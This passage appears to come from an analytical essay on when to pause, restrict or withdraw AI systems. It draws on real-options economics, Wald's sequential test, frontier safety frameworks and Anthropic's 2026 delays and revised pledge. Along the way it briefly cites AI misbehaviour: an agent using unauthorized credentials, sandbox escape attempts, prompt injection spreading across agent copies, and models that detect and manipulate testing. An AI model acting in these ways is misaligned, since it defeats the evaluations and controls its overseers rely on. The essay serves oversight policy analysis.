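5. The estimates are good enough to show that the benefit exceeds the cost.

The possibility of irreparable harm does not settle whether to pause, although people sometimes treat it as if it did. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher say that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, and one then weighs what remains against the costs as usual. The same weighing applies under the pause rule, so a small irreparable loss may not justify a pause, while a large loss that people can mostly repair may. The other four claims are harder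 to defend.

### Pausing also has costs that nobody can recover

In the forest example, only one choice is irreversible, but an operator that pauses an AI system may also lose some customers for good. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the same difficulty with pollution, where there are two opposing reasons for caution. A society might emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or spend less on pollution controls in case they turn out to be wasted.

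Pindyck (2001) quantified this conflict in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. In his simplest model, a society can spend $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant now, or wait ten years and then decide. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, which after ten years will become either $10 or $30, with equal odds. An ordinary comparison favours acting now, because the emissions would do $2.5 billion of damage. But if the society can never recover the $2 billion, waiting is better by $87 million, because the money would be wasted if the damage turned out to be low.

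The result reverses if the pollution lasts longer. When Pindyck halved the rate at which it disperses, acting now was better by $162 million. The result also reverses if the policy is easier to undo. If the society can recover 90 percent of the money by cancelling the policy after ten years, acting now is better by $98 million. The right to cancel is worth nothing if the society can recover less than 62.5 percent, because cancelling would not be worthwhile even after good news.

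An operator therefore can't assume that a pause keeps its options open just because it can restart the system. It also needs to estimate how much it would get back. Suppose that in the invented example, one customer in twenty leaves for good during the pause, and the system would otherwise have earned 10 a month for another year. Losing those customers adds 6 to the cost of the pause, for a total of 18, which is more than the 16 it saves.

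The argument for acting early still holds, but this objection means that operators should look for ways to lower the cost of stopping. An operator that warns customers in advance, keeps a fallback available or pauses only the suspect feature will lose fewer customers, so it can act on weaker evidence. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that if stopping and restarting cost nothing, uncertainty about the future has no effect on timing, and comparing current returns with current costs is enough.

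Greater uncertainty can be a reason to wait or a reason to act now. In Pindyck's model, widening the range of possible damage from $10–$30 to $0–$40 raised the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million, because the society would regret its spending more if the damage turned out to be zero. Saphores and Carr, however, found that emissions should be cut at once when uncertainty about the environment is large enough. They found no simple rule when it is smaller. Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak argument for either pausing or waiting. It matters what the operator is uncertain about and which mistake it could later correct.

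### Running the system also teaches

If a pause cut off the evidence that comes from use, it might leave the operator no wiser and with less money.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that depends on development from learning that doesn't. A company that wants to know whether there is oil under the seabed, for example, has to drill. They agree that the case for some development is stronger when development is the only source of information. But they thought this was less common in environmental decisions, where the main unknown is usually what would be lost. A biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the forest.

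Investigators can likewise learn a lot about a suspect AI system while it is off by reading its logs, replaying earlier sessions and running new tests, as OpenAI did with the long-running model that uploaded its work to GitHub. But they may miss faults that appear only when real customers use the system, which lowers q in the rule. In the example, an investigation that found fewer than 60 percent of faults would not be worth the month it took.

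Fisher and Hanemann add that the amount of development needed to learn something also matters. If one exploratory well can settle the question, the need to settle it doesn't justify a whole oil field. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for AI, in which a company can adopt a system fully, run a limited pilot or wait. The pilot beats waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, while learning that comes only from full production is a reason to adopt at once. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, wrote about adopting AI for profit, and his model includes no harm to outsiders. The model therefore can't show that a suspect system should stay in full use, but its case for a limited trial still applies.

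The operator in the example could keep the system on for a tenth of its users during the month of investigation. It would lose 9 in earnings and pay nothing to restart. Real use would help investigators find 90 percent of faults, saving an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 400 = 18. The remaining users would still be exposed to a tenth of the possible loss, an average of 2. The net gain would be 18 − 9 − 2 = 7, compared with 4 for a full pause.

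This works only if the harm is proportional to the number of users, as with a chatbot that gives bad advice. If an agent could leak an entire customer database in one session, removing nine-tenths of its users might prevent much less than nine-tenths of the harm, and a full pause would be safer.

### Options that nobody will use

The calculation assumes that an operator will repair the system if the investigation finds a fault and restart it if not, but real companies may do neither. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) examines a similar problem in business projects. Executives often defend a risky project as an option because they can spend a little at first and stop if the results are poor. Adner and Levinthal object that companies are bad at stopping, and that splitting a large payment into small ones provides no flexibility unless they can stop.

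Projects are hard to end partly because nobody can prove they have failed. A technology that missed its target might have reached it with more money, or sold well in a different market. People who work on a project also know less about the alternatives than their executives do, and their careers may depend on its survival. At one company Adner and Levinthal spoke to, managers had a "death row" of projects that everyone agreed should end but that were repeatedly allowed to continue.

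A pause could fail in the same way. The team that built the system will usually be able to argue that a worrying result came from an unrealistic test. If the operator is going to restart the system regardless of what the investigators find, the pause loses 12 and achieves nothing. In the example, the pause is worthwhile only if the operator is at least 75 percent likely to act on a discovery.

The opposite failure is a pause that never ends. Investigators can't prove that a system has no faults, so someone who wants to keep it off can always ask for another test. Suppose the pause has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent by default, and the system would otherwise have run for two years. The operator loses about 22 on average from this possibility alone, far more than the pause was worth.

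Adner and Levinthal recommend limiting in advance what a project may become, with milestones, strict deadlines and formal decisions about whether to continue. For a pause, this means writing down what the investigators will test, which results would keep the system off, and when someone must decide. The operator should settle these terms before an incident, because agreement is likely to be harder during one.

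A rigid plan, however, might require the operator to restart even if investigators looking for one fault discover another that nobody had thought of. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, argue that a process that makes it efficient to stop a project also limits what a company can do with unexpected discoveries. They therefore see the difficulty of stopping as involving a strategic choice, where some commentators had seen a simple matter of implementation. Safety investigations probably need an exception for serious new findings. The exception should be narrow, since an operator that can extend a pause for any new concern is no longer committed to ending it.

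### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows the probability that a particular system has a serious fault, so a figure such as 5 percent is an assumption. Adner and Levinthal point out that option calculations suit risks with known odds, such as a roll of dice, and are much harder to apply when the odds are unknown. Many of the worst faults in AI systems are new, so there may be no record from which to estimate their odds.

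An operator can still use the rule by calculating how likely a fault must be for pausing to be worthwhile. In the example, the threshold is 12 ÷ (0.8 × 400) = 3.75 percent, or 7.5 percent if monitoring would catch half of all faults. People who can't say whether the chance is 5 or 15 percent may agree that it exceeds 3.75 percent. If their estimates range from 1 to 10 percent, the calculation doesn't settle whether to pause, but it shows that they should investigate the chance of a fault first. Setting such a threshold from incident data is a separate task.

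The OECD makes a related point that waiting to act on climate change, where some of the probabilities are also unknown, can still have value if it gives people better information about those probabilities. A pause might let people find out whether a strange incident was an isolated accident or the result of something the system does regularly.

Few studies have measured how much option value contributes, and their results vary. A 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, cited by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefited the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the chance to learn for another year before committing was worth over three-quarters of what people would pay for the improvement.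 An operator with limited time should probably start with the basic quantities, especially the size of the loss and how much of it people could repair, because a tenfold error in either would outweigh any refinement of the method.

### Very large losses

The rule multiplies the chance of a fault by the loss, so a large enough loss can justify a pause however unlikely the fault is. If the loss in the example were 400 million instead of 400, the operator should pause at a chance of about 4 in 100 million. No one can tell a chance that small from one ten times smaller. Someone could use the same argument to stop almost any system by describing a terrible enough outcome.

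One reply is that a pause has to be able to find the fault. Suppose someone proposes a disaster with a loss of 1 billion and a chance of one in a million. The average loss is 1,000, which seems to justify a pause costing 12 many times over. But if nobody can say what to look for, the investigation may have only a 1 percent chance of finding the cause. It then saves 10, and the pause isn't worthwhile. A vague warning justifies less than a specific one, even when both describe the same catastrophe. (If the danger is credible and no investigation could reduce it, the operator has a case for withdrawal, which doesn't depend on learning anything.)

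A large loss also doesn't justify an endless series of pauses, because each clean result makes a fault less likely. In the original example, an investigation that finds nothing reduces the chance of a fault from 5 percent to about 1 percent. A second month off would cost 10 in lost earnings and save only 3.3, so the operator should restart. If the loss were a hundred times larger, at 40,000, the operator should extend the pause from one month to four. The fourth month would still save 13.5, but a fifth would save only 2.7. This assumes that each month's investigation has an 80 percent chance of finding a fault that earlier ones missed. The investigators would therefore have to try new methods, because repeating a test that has already missed the fault would teach them very little.

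Stopping may also risk a very large loss, for example if a hospital relies on the system to detect attacks on its network or an emergency service uses it to direct ambulances. The cost of the pause then has to include a small chance of disaster too. Averages are a poor guide when the operator could not recover from one of these disasters. Under the rule, a 1 percent chance of losing 40,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 400, but a company with 10,000 in the bank could survive losing 400 and not 40,000.

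## How early to act

The pause rule compares pausing now with never pausing. An operator that expects to intervene at some point must also choose when, which raises a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is an early Royal Commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads. They were early enough to shape the car's development, but they didn't foresee its more serious harms.

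Later writers call this Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge thought forecasts of a technology's effects were too poor to rely on. He advised choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and did not conclude that people should always act early.

Developers of open-weight models face a harsher dilemma because they have to decide before anyone has seen the model in wide use. The developer of a hosted model may have months or years to learn more before too many people depend on it. The best date to act then depends on how people learn about the harm.

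### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled an economy of many industries, each of which can adopt a new technology that makes its output grow faster. It may turn out that the technology could be disastrously misused, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. Under these assumptions, society does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence in its safety grows. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They also found that companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage, and that a single rule for every industry helps but generally doesn't fully correct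 this.

A model can assume that evidence of harm arrives with time, however few people use the technology. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), showed that the best speed of adoption depends heavily on this assumption. If regulators learn about harms only by seeing AI in use, slower adoption also delays the discovery of those harms. It is then generally better to adopt faster, especially if people can reverse the adoption.

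A fast rollout can be better than a slow one, but the case for expanding slowly gets stronger the longer a harm takes to appear. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one session in a million. The first case takes 100 days to occur on average at 10,000 sessions a day, and ten days at 100,000. The same number of people have been harmed by then, so faster use brings the discovery forward by three months without harming anyone else, provided someone recognises the first case at once. But if the advice takes 30 days to make a patient ill, the slow rollout harms another 0.3 people on average before anyone notices, while the fast one harms another three.

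### What a speed limit guarantees

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society is because it keeps a disproportionate share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

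An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator raises or holds steady as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information. It then forbids the firm to go faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy:

- No tax, cap or other rule in their model gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however keen it is to gamble. If such a firm goes slower than the cap, it does so because waiting may bring bad news about the technology, and the more cautious society gains from that restraint as well.
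- If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Other rules may offer the same guarantee at the start, but at some point the regulator would do better by changing them.

Neither theorem determines how tight the cap should be. That depends on how dangerous the regulator believes the technology is, and an optimistic regulator might set a cap that barely restricts the firm. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so a different rule might work better for a particular firm whose motives the regulator understood. In the model, the technology can only grow, so the closest it comes to a pause is a fixed cap, and it does not include withdrawal.

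The theorems are therefore more useful for expanding a deployed system than for withdrawing one. A company might offer an agent to 1 percent of its customers, then 10 percent, then everyone, and wait at each level long enough for slow harms to appear. This matters most when the company can't reduce access later, for instance because other businesses have built products on the agent. If it can easily cut the agent back to 1 percent, Joshua Gans's argument for learning through use is stronger.

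### When a later pause removes more risk

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University asks when a company developing advanced AI should stop for safety research. In his main scenario, the company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He sets the chance of an irreversible loss of human control along the way at 75 percent. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as judgments rather than estimates. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent.

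The danger has two sources: keeping the current AI in use, and moving to a stronger one. A pause in development stops only the danger of moving on. On the simplest assumptions, the net benefit of a month's pause is

**m × A − w**

where m is the protection that a month of research adds, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current AI for that month. Li Gan measures danger as an accumulated hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance is an H of 1.386. At the start, a month's pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The saving shrinks as development goes on, because the current AI becomes more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. Just before month 16 it turns negative.

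Waiting can still be right if stronger AI makes safety research more productive, or if what researchers learn early no longer applies to later systems. Li Gan proves that a later pause removes more risk exactly when its extra protection after the later date exceeds the protection lost between the two dates plus any increase in danger during the pause itself. He works this out for a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research:

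| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

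A long wait helps only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains just 3 percentage points over pausing at once. If productivity stays the same and all the early knowledge still applies, Li Gan's formula gives a fall of about 51 points for a pause that starts in month 9.2, which is 9 points worse than pausing at once. A planner who is unsure which of these two cases will hold should wait only if about 75 percent sure that it will be the first.

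The comparison of dates applies to deployed systems with one important change, but the figures don't, because the calculation concerns development. In Li Gan's calculation, late pauses fail partly because a dangerous AI stays in use while the researchers work, so w counts against pausing. A deployment pause takes that AI out of use, so w counts in favour of pausing. The operator loses the service instead, and that loss also tends to grow as people come to depend on the system. A late deployment pause may therefore be worth making even where a late development pause is not.

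### The dispute over timing

People who favour acting early stress that nobody knows how much time is left. Suppose a fault will become too widespread to correct at some point in the next year, with every date equally likely, and a repair takes three months to develop. If work starts today, the repair has a 75 percent chance of being ready in time. If it starts in three months, the chance is 50 percent. If the fault is spreading twice as fast as the operator thinks, the deadline falls within six months. Starting today then gives a 50 percent chance, and starting in three months gives none.

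An error of that size is quite possible. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A schedule based on the earlier rate would have been far too slow.

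Correcting a system may also become harder as copies spread and people come to depend on it. Early action is also more robust to some kinds of ignorance. Li Gan tested several rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. A year-long pause near the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowered the risk under all ten, by between 21 and 68 points. The results of a ceiling on monthly danger, which has little effect until the danger is high, ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. Delay late in development worked well when stronger AI or more computing power made safety research more productive, or when the danger continued after the 18 months.

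One objection to acting early is that a pause may end before anyone can do the useful research. Investigators can't study how an agent behaves in month-long tasks if no agent can yet work for a month. The objection is most persuasive when someone can name the research that has to wait. Securing servers or building a way to cut off an agent's credentials doesn't depend on a stronger model, so waiting does little to help that work.

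Another objection is that developers catch up after a pause. In Li Gan's scenario, the available computing power doubles every six months, whether or not the company is using it for research. A company that pauses for 12 months at the start and then puts its usual share of computing power into research therefore progresses faster than it would have without the pause. By his equations, the 12-month pause delays the final stage by only about five months.

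Li Gan calculates that that 12-month pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it, because catching up takes the company more quickly through the later stages, when the AI in use is most dangerous. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. Both results assume that taking a step twice as fast does not make the step itself more dangerous. If haste leads to more mistakes, catching up could make the pause harmful, as critics of early pauses fear.

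If a company pauses releases but keeps building models, its users may eventually jump several versions at once, with less chance to notice what each version changed. The company can prevent this by releasing the versions one at a time when the pause ends.

An early pause also gives rivals time to catch up. According to Li Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Using part of that year for an early pause leaves less for a later one. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), describes a hypothetical company that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it gets there first and a 60 percent chance if someone else does, and argues that stopping alone would be a bad bet for that company.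 The 80 percent is the company's assessment of itself, however, and a rival could use the same reasoning.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the presence of rivals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead could allow. On this view, a country that saved its lead for the perfect moment would still not have enough time.

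How much rivals matter in deciding whether to pause a deployed system depends on the harm. If an agent leaks its customers' passwords, switching it off stops those leaks whatever competitors do. But a pause by one company may achieve little if criminals are using its model to write scam messages and can switch to an equally good one elsewhere.

### Conditional pauses

An operator can also decide early what would make it stop a system, and prepare to do so, but keep the system running until that happens. The company with the coding agent could announce in January that if the agent uses unauthorised credentials in two customers' files, the company will remove the agent's write access for every customer that day. Until then, customers could keep using the agent as before.

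A conditional pause works when the warning comes before the worst harm. A company can tolerate the misuse of two passwords if that prompts it to pause the agent before something worse happens. But if the first visible sign would be the theft of every customer's data, a conditional pause would begin too late, and the company should restrict the agent's access beforehand.

Amodei's legislative proposals would have the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects the judgments to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is immature. His group would prefer to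 limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require judging how dangerous a particular model is.

The length of a conditional pause can also be hard to predict. Li Gan's ceiling on monthly danger is a conditional rule that, in his main scenario, leaves development alone for 13 months and then slows it as much as necessary. This delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A company willing to accept a one-year delay might abandon the rule if it learned that the delay would be more than four years.

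Some conditions for slowing down depend on what other companies do rather than on danger. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recalls that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. In June 2026 the blogger had called it a pledge that "never has to be kept", reasoning that one rival would always refuse. Such a condition protects a company from falling behind, but it doesn't protect against a fault in the company's own system.

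### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced several delays that were not conditional on what rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. This built on his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which had asked for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

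Scripps News reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also reports that the company promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

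The training delay is the clearest case of acting without a specific danger sign. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. He does not say this about the hold on releases. According to Tech Trenches, that hold lasts until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse, so it may be a response to a known weakness.

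Delaying training makes sense if Anthropic uses the time well. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, so Anthropic needs the protection in place before the model exists. Work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards can start before any sign of danger, and Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to these areas and that more than 100 others would follow.

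The delay looks much less effective as a way to slow AI down. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgments are compatible, since Amodei is comparing the delay with a commercial lead, while Lifland is estimating its effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

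The 14-day wait is short, but it applies to every new frontier model. In the terms used for deployed systems, it is a capability restriction on a model in internal use. Anthropic may run the model but may not yet use it to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches notes that safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Lifland estimates that following the rule until AI can do nearly all white-collar work would delay that point by about four weeks. The legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay it by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes both and wants a longer wait. A fixed period is also practical because nobody has to prove that the model is safe before the restriction ends.

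Other critics find the steps too small or too hard to check. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. The blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something, because in October it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company could check the dates, if it lets them publish their findings.

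The delays did not obviously hurt Anthropic on the stock market. WPXI reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had also released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier and kept selling them. The steps applied to models not yet released to the public, so no customer lost anything. Withdrawing a widely used model without a sign of danger would be much more disruptive.

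The steps also have no stated condition for ending. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents them as experiments and says Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

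## How much evidence should trigger an intervention

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 without any sign of danger. But an operator will usually look for some evidence of a fault before interrupting a system already in use, because a mistaken interruption harms the people who rely on the system. Requiring stronger evidence leads to fewer false stops but more cases where the operator should have stopped the system and didn't.

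### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a false stop costs F, and a missed stop costs M more than stopping in time would have. If the chance of a fault is p, an operator that carries on can expect to lose p × M, and one that stops can expect to lose (1 − p) × F. Stopping is better when

**p > F ÷ (F + M)**

A cheap intervention that the operator can easily lift requires much less evidence than an expensive one. Suppose the coding agent that used a stray password would do $50,000 of damage in another day if it is faulty. Removing its write access for the day would prevent the damage but cost customers $1,000 if the agent turned out to be sound, so the company should do it if the chance of a fault is above 2 percent. If the company could prevent the damage only by withdrawing the agent, and this would cost $25,000 if the agent was sound, the chance of a fault would have to be above 33 percent.

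If an operator sets a low threshold for stopping a release, most of its stops will be false alarms. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 releases have a serious fault, and a test raises an alarm for 18 of them but also for 49 of the 980 sound ones. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false, yet stopping at every alarm is still right if failing to stop a faulty release does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as stopping a sound one. Staff need to know beforehand that most alarms will be false, or they may decide after the first few that the test doesn't work.

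According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers) to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless request is blocked may still get help. Such a wide margin would be much harder to defend if Anthropic could respond only by closing the programmer's account.

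### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to make a decision while evidence is still coming in. To use his method, an operator chooses a tolerable rate of incidents, an intolerable rate, and how much risk it will accept of mistaking either rate for the other. It then keeps a running score of which rate better fits the record so far.

Suppose an operator can tolerate 1 serious incident per 10,000 sessions but not 3. It accepts a 5 percent risk of stopping a system at the tolerable rate and a 10 percent risk of clearing one at the intolerable rate. An incident is three times as likely at the intolerable rate, so each one adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, to the score. At the intolerable rate, 10,000 sessions would also bring two more incidents on average, so every 10,000 sessions subtract 2:

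**score = 1.10 × incidents − 2 × (sessions ÷ 10,000)**

The accepted risks determine where the test ends. The operator stops the system if the score rises above ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89, clears it if the score falls below ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25, and keeps counting in between. Four incidents in 5,000 sessions give 4.39 − 1 = 3.39, so the operator stops the system. With no incidents, the operator clears the system after about 11,300 sessions.

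| Serious incidents | Stop if they all happen within | Clear if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11,300 sessions |
| 1 | Never enough | 16,700 sessions |
| 2 | Never enough | 22,200 sessions |
| 3 | 2,000 sessions | 27,700 sessions |
| 4 | 7,500 sessions | 33,200 sessions |
| 5 | 13,000 sessions | 38,700 sessions |

The operator can check the score after every session because Wald's limits allow for repeated checking. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the end, so someone who checked daily and stopped at the first bad result would have a false-stop rate far above the test's nominal 5 percent.

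They also make it easy to match the required evidence to the intervention. If the operator only plans to remove write access, it might accept a 20 percent risk of a false stop. The limit then falls to 1.50, and two incidents in the first 3,500 sessions are enough to reach it. The operator could restrict the system at 1.50 and withdraw it only at 2.89.

However, people are harmed while the evidence builds up. By Wald's approximate formula, a system at the intolerable incident rate runs for about 18,000 sessions on average before the test ends, long enough for five or six serious incidents.

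### Where counting incidents fails

Counting incidents works badly for catastrophes, because an operator should not wait for several of them before intervening. If the tolerable rate were 1 in 10 million sessions and the intolerable rate 3 in 10 million, the operator would need more than 11 million uneventful sessions to clear the system. The operator can instead count near misses, such as attempts to leave a sandbox or use a forbidden password, but this helps only if milder, detectable events precede the catastrophe.

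Wald's test also assumes that incidents are independent. Four incidents caused by one customer's faulty installation could push the score past the limit even though the system works properly for everyone else. The test could also miss a real problem, which is more dangerous. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a malicious web page that fools one agent may fool thousands in an afternoon. Even 11,300 sessions without an incident are very little evidence of how the system would handle an attack that nobody has tried yet.

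Test sessions may not count as evidence at all if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic declines to guarantee the safety of a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Real use is a better source of evidence, but only if someone notices the incidents. If monitoring catches half of them, a system at the intolerable rate appears to have 1.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, and the statistical test clears it about three times in four instead of one time in ten.

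### Halting conditions in safety frameworks

AI developers' published triggers mostly depend on what a model can do, and rarely on how often it has caused harm. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development.

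The conditions were weaker than those counts suggest. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a clear policy to stop when safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50 percent on it, and eight scored 25 percent or less. The four companies with the top score all left themselves room:

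- OpenAI promised to halt development at its "Critical" level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but used vaguer language about deployment.
- Meta promised to stop if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A rival's equally dangerous release could therefore remove the obligation.
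- xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Most companies also described dangerous capabilities in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", without saying how much uplift counts as meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no framework set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

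Stelling and colleagues scored written frameworks, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. A bigger limitation for operators of deployed systems is that the frameworks concentrate on whether to build or release a model. Anthropic's 2025 framework came closest to a continuing test like Wald's. For models under its stricter safeguards, it required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk remained acceptable and to review the system regularly.

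### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the framework with a version that kept the existing safeguards but dropped the promise to pause.

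Anthropic gives competition as the main reason. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its models had come close to some thresholds, but that no one could tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

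In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe a further justification for the change, which is that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, since a declaration would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. They worry that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a published report is unlikely to have the same effect.

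Williams and Freund nonetheless came to prefer that Anthropic back away from its pledge honestly rather than maintain a promise it would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. The pledge had also always been conditional, because a footnote in the old framework let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily take it for a binding commitment. Some had good reason to take it that way. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. Because the exception could cancel the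 main promise, it should have been stated more prominently than in a footnote.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither promise covers a dangerous model when companies are in a close race and careless about safety.

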